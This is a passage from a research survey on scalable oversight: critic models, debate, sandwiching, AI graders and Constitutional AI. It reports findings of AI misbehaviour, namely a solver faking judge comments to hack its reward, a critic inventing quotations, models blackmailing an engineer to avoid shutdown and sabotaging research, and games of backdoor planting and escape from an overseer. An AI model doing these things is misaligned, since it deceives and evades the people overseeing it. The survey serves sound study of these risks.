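C_saved is the time a correct comment saves, C_verify is the time it takes to check a comment, and C_false is the time lost to a false alarm. Suppose these are 60, 5 and 10 minutes. A comment that is 80% likely to be correct saves an expected 48 − 5 − 2 = 41 minutes, and one that is 20% likely saves 12 − 5 − 8 = −1 minute. A comment about style that would save only one minute isn't worth showing even when it is certainly correct, because checking it takes five.

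People who receive too many false alarms may stop reading written critiques. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an educational AI product in which model-based evaluators sent suspicious outputs to human analysts. The main problem in practice was the number of false alarms, so the developers ran the same evaluator several times on each output.

Trębacz and colleagues also accept missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms in reviews that people read. They make the opposite choice for the automatic checks used in training, where no person has to read the results and an oversensitive check does less harm. They treat the two as separate tasks because a reviewer designed for one would be poorly suited to the other.

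### Critics in everyday use

According to Trębacz and colleagues, CriticGPT's design was unsuitable for practical use because it reviewed short pieces of code in isolation, whereas many real bugs depend on how a change affects the rest of a project. Their newer reviewer can search the whole project and run the code. In tests on open-source software, this helped it find more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms.

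By October 2025 the reviewer was checking every proposed change inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46%. These numbers support the earlier finding that critics can identify problems people consider worth fixing. They don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed, and a programmer may follow a comment without checking that it is right. OpenAI also saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, but without a control group it can't be sure the reviewer was the reason.

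The reviewer's results also bear on the assumption that checking is easier than producing. It found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation used to write the program. Its performance fell faster with less computation on model-written code, which most needs checking, than on human-written code.

Studies at other companies give little evidence that critics save time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that most developers thought an automated reviewer improved their code, but they spent extra effort answering its comments and still needed human reviews. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to start from an AI-written review, though this depended on how serious the change was and how well they knew the code.

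### Over-reliance

A critic can also change where a person looks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 experienced developers to review programs with planted problems. Some started without a review, some started with one by GPT-4, and others started with one that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic.

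| Starting point | Planted problems in the final review | Problems reported in total | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from its review kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found few other planted problems. They reported more problems in total, but most of the extra ones were less serious. GPT-4's review seems to have replaced part of their own search without adding much. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and with only 24 reviews in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automatic review only after people have finished their own.

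The same effect could influence which flaws a reward model learns to penalise. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that language models reviewing scientific papers focus too much on the appendices, though it didn't test whether the models' criticisms were valid. A labeller who followed such a critic would also give the appendices too much weight.

Verdicts pose a greater risk than comments because a labeller can simply accept them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of whom saw labels suggested by a model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them feel more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Testing models against these assisted labels raised some scores by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers could likewise overestimate a reward model's accuracy if they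 test it on comparisons made with the help of a similar model.

AI assistance also affects real evaluations. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment that offered reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, AI feedback on 20,000 reviews. About 27% of these reviewers revised their reviews, and readers found the revised versions more informative. The paper also cites an analysis in which AI-assisted reviews gave slightly higher scores than other reviews of the same papers. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, assistance lowered the ratings, so its effect probably depends on what the assistant writes.

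### Showing evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how to avoid this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict and its level of confidence.

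Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 80.6% of the time. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Using human judgments for those sentences and the assistant's judgments for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed people different parts of the assistant's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing its verdicts, explanations and confidence levels led people to rely on the assistant too much. Seeing only its search results and quotations helped them when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is clearer evidence of a benefit than CriticGPT provided, because the researchers measured correct judgments instead of the number of flaws found, and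 people and the assistant together did better than either alone.

As raters gained experience, the quotations stopped helping them, and forms of help that included the assistant's opinion made their judgments worse. Most other studies tested people in a single session, so they could not have detected this, whereas professional labellers may do the same task for months. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still calls for controlled studies of how reviewing AI-written code affects people's fatigue, skills and willingness to trust the AI.

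## Debate, and tests of whether assistance makes judgments more accurate

If people can't judge a task, it is hard to find out whether help has improved their judgment. Suppose two labellers disagree about which of two long Apollo histories is more accurate, and only one of them has read a critic's comments. Nobody can tell whether the comments helped unless somebody else knows which history is more accurate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as a basic problem for scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to keep supervision reliable on tasks that people cannot evaluate well alone. The labellers' confidence isn't enough to show that the comments helped, because training can make wrong answers more convincing.

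### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called **sandwiching**. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts work with the model until they trust the results, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then check the results. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, and doctors assess the advice. The non-experts are in the same position as people supervising a future model that knows more than they do, except that in the test experts can find their mistakes.

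*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simpler version, run at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story, while the 52-billion-parameter model could read all of it.

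| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points or more above both the model alone and people alone. They asked it about each option separately, restarted the conversation to see whether it would repeat an answer, and requested quotations they could look up in the story.

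They also became too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy, to 80%, slightly above it. When the group's vote gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

The experiment was small and in some ways easy. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People supervising a model on questions nobody can answer couldn't learn this way. The researchers left out two of the ten participants because they scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. This kept the model more capable than the remaining participants, but it also removed the people assistance was least likely to help.

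### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

Bowman and colleagues' participants could recognise some correct answers that they couldn't have produced alone. Jan Leike relied on a similar difference between recognising and producing good work when he defended OpenAI's alignment strategy in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* in late 2022. Under this strategy, models would eventually do most alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and people would evaluate it with help from other models. This saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than doing it.

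Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and customers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference where a paper usually takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Two committees reviewing the same papers there still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

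Leike also lists exceptions. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Work designed to deceive is harder to check than honest work. A malicious model could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists often think about a class called NP, which by definition contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside that class, checking can be harder than generating. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification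 and verifier’s law* gives more ordinary examples. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but testing its effects on health would take years.

Critics of OpenAI's plan applied the objection to alignment research. Leike acknowledges that researchers disagree about which theoretical work in the field counts as progress. Some proposals might fail only in models far more capable than today's, and by then a failure could be dangerous. People also accept informal arguments that contain hidden flaws, and a model trained on their approval could learn to write more such arguments.

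Leike replies that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, human researchers would have the same problem, because nobody could convince others to use a correct solution. This shows that the field needs reliable evaluation, but not that such evaluation exists. He also replies, more practically, that evaluators can reject any work whose claims they can't verify. They then wouldn't need to recognise every good proposal, though they would lose some good ideas and people might have to do some tasks themselves.

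Leike notes in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that they would also have critics to point out flaws. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests starting with the kinds of alignment research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, then using the results to help with more conceptual work. Wei similarly notes that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths problem.

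### How debate works

A critic's comment can be wrong, and the evaluator may not be able to tell. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that lets another model respond to the criticism, in *AI safety via debate* (2018):

1. Two models see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making statements to support their own answer or attack the other.
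3. A judge, who may know much less than either model, reads the debate and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose one model says that a 300-page history of Apollo is accurate, and the other says that page 212 gives the wrong date for Apollo 11's return. The first model replies that page 212 is about Apollo 12. The judge can settle the dispute by reading one page.

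The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one part that the judge can check. If this holds, honest arguments should win, and models trained against each other should learn to make them. The trained model could then answer users' questions without a debate.

The claim can fail when a false argument is very long. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The honest model may detect that the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the wrong step. If it challenges a step at random, there is a 99.9% chance that the judge will find nothing wrong. Researchers call arguments like this obfuscated arguments.

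Leike discusses an example in which a model falsely says that a large number is prime. To refute this in a debate, the opponent would have to find a divisor, which can be much harder than running a statistical test for primes. He answers that a model could explain the test to the judge, who could then accept its result as evidence. If a model has only an intuition that it can't explain, the judge should reject the claim.

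The honest side may also need too much computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that in the original theory the honest model could use a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the number doubles with each added unit of size, a problem of size 50 takes about 10¹⁵ steps. They designed debates that the honest model can win in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest model uses exponentially many. If the number grows as the cube of the size, for example, a problem of size 50 takes 125,000 steps. Such proofs concern ideal players and judges, so they don't show how real models and people will behave.

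### Debate and consultancy

Experiments usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which one model argues for an answer the researchers assigned and the judge can question the model. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which a model argues persuasively for a wrong answer and nobody argues against it.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the first debate experiments, in which people debated QuALITY questions for one or two turns without significantly improving the judges' accuracy.

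In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) obtained much better results on QuALITY with three-round debates between copies of GPT-4 Turbo. Each question had two possible answers. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the arguments, in which software had marked the quotations that matched the text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
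|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Making debaters more persuasive helped because it improved arguments for the correct answer more than arguments for the wrong one.

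However, the judges didn't have access to the story, so much of the benefit may have come from receiving relevant quotations. The experiment shows that judges can use evidence they couldn't have found, but not that they can follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including maths, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat the judge working alone when only the debaters could read a source text, but gave little or no advantage on the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

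In another version, the models chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. In debate, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often. A policy trained on the debate verdicts would therefore get less reward for its mistakes.

### A fairer measure of oversight

Judge accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a method works. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever a model says. In a quick test on maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be very accurate without providing any oversight.

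They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth:

agent score difference = ln p_true − ln p_false

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the correct answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after a model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. If the judge believes every argument equally, the difference is zero and a model gains nothing from honesty.

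In their experiment, the researchers used a variant that avoids infinite values and simplifies to 2 · (p_true − p_false). Debate scored about 1.4, the judge alone 1.24 and consultancy about 0.3. By this formula, the judge's belief in an answer was higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by about 70 percentage points in debate, 62 with no help and about 15 in consultancy.

Much of debate's apparent advantage in earlier studies may therefore come from comparing it with a method that makes judgments less accurate. The experiment used only 100 school maths problems and one judge, GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't precisely measure debate's smaller advantage over giving the judge no help.

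### Debate as a source of reward labels

Rewarding a policy requires judging its own answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether debate improves these judgments. One model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then labels the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy comparison, the model defends its solution without a critic.

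The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule behind patterns on a grid. The researchers averaged two F1 scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying wrong ones, so that a judge who approved everything would score badly.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
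| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is useful for training, because approving a wrong answer reinforces it.

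Debate didn't help the other two pairs because the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions for themselves less often. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67–82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and often summarised what the critic had said instead.

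These results complicate Leike's case. In all five pairs, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. Models that solved 60–74% of problems judged 76–91% of solutions correctly, although random guessing would be right half the time. The debater had this advantage even where debate failed, so it wasn't enough on its own. The critic also had to know something the judge didn't, and the judge had to check it.

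The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit. Removing the later exchanges left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs where debate had helped, so one independent critique was almost as useful as a debate and took less computation. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They also didn't train a policy on the labels.

### Training a policy through debate

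In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as both solver and critic on competition maths problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which received no training and never saw the correct answers.

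The judge assessed each solution eight times. If it approved the solution six times, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge or the critic had written them, and 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra 2 points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

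The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations and the judge accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable. A reply did not help the normal judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

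Asking the judge to compare two solutions without a critic led to faster reward hacking than asking about one solution at a time, even though comparisons are the usual way to collect human judgments.

A further test compared the critic's ability to evaluate solutions with its ability to convince the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on correct answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore be good at evaluation without making its judge much more accurate. All these tasks had definite answers, so the results may not carry over to advice or research proposals.

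### People and weaker models as judges

Most of these studies used models as judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people, each on one pair of statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between the two statements, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

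Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The starting figure was low because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. After the debate, participants choosing between two statements were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues' human judges did far better, but they could rely on verified quotations.

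Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

Models benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers therefore can't assume that a debate format that works for model judges will work for human judges, or the reverse.

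An adversarial format may not suit every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this method beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with stronger judges. The likely reason is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed chain of steps than to decide between two sophisticated arguments.

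### When the overseen model pulls ahead

A judge that can supervise today's model might fail with a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly this happens by having models of different ability play four games. One was debate, and in the other three an overseer had to identify a hidden killer among villagers, find a backdoor in a program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping.

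They rated every model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

If the opponent's rating in the game is 400 points higher, the overseer wins one time in 11. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters weren't harder to judge. In the backdoor game, extra ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, though they weren't better at hiding a working one. How well oversight keeps up with more capable models therefore depends on the task, which fits the objection that evaluation has no general advantage.

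Engels and colleagues also modelled a chain like the one in recursive reward modelling, but with each model overseeing the next directly. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If three stages each succeed 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9³). Smaller steps make each stage easier but require more stages, so the best number of stages depends on the game.

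With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the villagers game, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. These estimates generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's figure is close to the 50% that a judge would get by flipping a coin.

These estimates come from simple games in which the models were prompted to deceive, and from trends that may not continue in stronger models. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but in a real chain a mistake in training one model could affect how well that model oversees the next.

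## AI graders in place of human evaluators

With an **AI grader**, developers train on a model's judgement of an answer instead of a person's. By contrast, a labeller who reads a critic's comments or a debate transcript still decides which answer is better.

Like an AI grader, an ordinary reward model scores answers without a person present, but it learned its standard from people's comparisons. An AI grader usually takes its standard from written instructions, which may be a few general principles or a detailed rubric. People write these instructions, and may also supply a small set of labels they trust and audit the grader by checking a sample of its verdicts.

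For the bedtime story about the Moon, a developer could write "prefer the story that is accurate and that a six-year-old can follow" and have a model compare a million pairs of stories. Human labellers taking five minutes per pair would need more than 80,000 hours. But different labellers make different mistakes, whereas a model that is wrong about how many people have walked on the Moon will tend to repeat the error in every pair.

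### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) replaced all human labels about harm with a model's judgments. An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human comparisons, had often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because labellers had rewarded evasive answers. The researchers wanted an assistant that would turn down a harmful request and explain why.

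They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. They also wrote a list of short principles, which they called a constitution. The model then produced its own demonstrations:

1. It answers a prompt designed to elicit harmful text.
2. It receives a randomly chosen principle and criticises its answer.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
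4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with new principles, for four rounds in total.

For example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then wrote in a critique that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy, and revised its answer to advise against it.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the new model helpful, they also trained it on the original model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

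The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned children. The first revision still usually removed most of the harmful content. Large models revised answers about as well without a critique, so a flawed critique did less damage here than it would if a labeller relied on it to judge an answer.

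The reward came from the same kind of principles. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model chose between them. One principle told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the grader's probability p for answer A as the label, which gives the loss

− p · ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) · ln σ(r_B − r_A)

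This is the usual loss for comparisons, except that the label p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest when r_A − r_B = ln[ p/(1 − p) ]. These graded labels worked much better than labels of only 0 or 1.

In another version, the grader wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.99 pushes the two scores 4.6 apart, and the resulting policies gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which reduces the largest gap to 0.41.

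A single reward model was trained on the 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual, starting from the model trained on the revisions.

The constitution therefore shaped both the demonstrations and the reward, with 16 principles for each. Reinforcement learning began with a policy that already gave the kind of answer the reward model favoured, so it had less to discover by trial and error. But an omission in the principles would affect both stages, and the KL penalty can't correct a fault the imitation model already has.

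Crowdworkers compared the 52-billion-parameter model trained with AI feedback with one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. They found the first model less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. However, the human labels about harm came from an earlier project whose instructions had led workers to reward evasion. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result therefore doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people with the same instructions would. AI feedback still has a practical advantage, because developers can rewrite a principle and generate new labels without hiring anyone.

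The method didn't prevent overoptimisation. After too much training, the policy became harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts.

### Anthropic's constitution in current training

Anthropic has used versions of this method on its Claude models since 2023. In January 2026, it replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. The document gives the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Training on this rule even where it doesn't help the person could teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The document keeps firm rules mainly for cases where a mistake would be very serious.

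Anthropic still uses Claude's constitution for both imitation and reward. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write texts that teach the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, and responses that follow it, and to rank possible responses. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview about the 20,000-word document, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) also discuss its use in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. The standard no longer comes only from people, because Claude models commented on drafts of the constitution and wrote first versions of some passages.

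*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the constitution helps. In earlier tests, models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas. Misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

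A set of conversations with a tenth as much text worked far better. In these, a user asks Claude for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts a response, then rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it. Training on the rewritten responses reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. Bai and colleagues had found that large models could do without critiques, but they always kept the revisions, so the two results are compatible.

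Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, before any training on conversations. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in another the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. They say that making rewards consistent with the constitution still needs work.

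Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a grader applies it. Gemma, for example, still favoured sycophancy when this constitution guided it.

### Getting more from a few expert critiques

Short principles may be too vague for specialised work, such as judging a research plan. An expert could judge such plans, but reinforcement learning may need 100,000 judgments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether a weaker grader could learn from far fewer expert critiques.

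They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model played the expert, writing a critique and giving a score out of 100. The grader started as a copy of the model in training. In the more successful of their two methods:

1. The expert critiques and scores answers from the untrained policy.
2. The grader learns to reproduce the critiques and scores through supervised fine-tuning.
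3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the grader's scores for several hundred steps.
4. The expert critiques answers from the current policy, the grader trains on these too, and reinforcement learning continues.

The other method changes the grader's instructions rather than its parameters. A strong model compares the expert's critiques of ten answers with the grader's and writes a rubric to bring the grader's critiques closer to the expert's. For the stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics at a time and used the three that produced the closest agreement with the expert. After every 50 steps of training, the expert scored 100 new answers. If the scores had fallen significantly, the researchers generated new rubrics.

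They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

(expert's score after training − score before) / (score after training directly on the expert − score before)

Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so 35% of the gain for stories is about 14 points.

| Source of the reward | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
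|---|---|---|
| Expert scores every answer | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained grader with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Grader with improved rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader fine-tuned on critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rubrics did not help Haiku, which already graded fairly well without them. Ye and Benton also tried using the expert's feedback to improve the policy's prompt without training the policy. This achieved nothing on stories and 25% on research plans.

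The written critiques were essential. A grader trained only on the expert's scores led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update, even though it had as many expert judgments as the largest fine-tuning run. A grader trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. This fits the view that a comparison or score alone leaves out most of what the judge knows.

Fresh feedback also mattered. When Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen policy, graders from the second and third rounds led to the full improvement, but the first-round grader, which had been given only answers from the untrained policy, didn't. Gao and colleagues had estimated the value of updating a reward model in rounds but hadn't tested it.

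These savings still leave a lot of work for a human expert. The smallest fine-tuning run used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 for each update. With three updates, that makes 7,500 critiques, or 2,500 hours at 20 minutes each. Human experts may also be less consistent than a single model. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, so the exact savings are uncertain.

### Weak critics for a stronger model

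An expert who knows more than the policy won't always exist. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) tested whether a weaker model could help by suggesting what to reconsider, without solving the task or choosing the better answer. A comment such as "check the boundary case" can help even if the weaker model couldn't handle that case itself.

The first experiment involved no training. A strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts produced a correct final answer.

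| Test | Strong model | Weak critic | Strong model alone | With critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4, 14 billion | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With a single attempt, the gain was only 1.5 points on the science questions but 10.5 on the instructions.

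Some of this improvement comes from getting a second try. The researchers also picked out critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where such critiques existed, and reused them on the model's other answers to the same question. With these bad critiques, the model still reached 88.0% on instructions, keeping about four-fifths of the gain. On science questions, it scored 83.3%, which eliminated the gain. Having the strong model revise its answers without a critique would have separated the effect of a second try from the effect of the critiques more cleanly.

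Jin and colleagues' training method, on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), aims to make the strong model answer as if it had received a critique:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
3. The software keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
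4. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the critique and gives its probabilities for each next token of the original answer. Training moves the strong model's own probabilities, calculated without the critique, towards these.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

With f as the critique, the loss is

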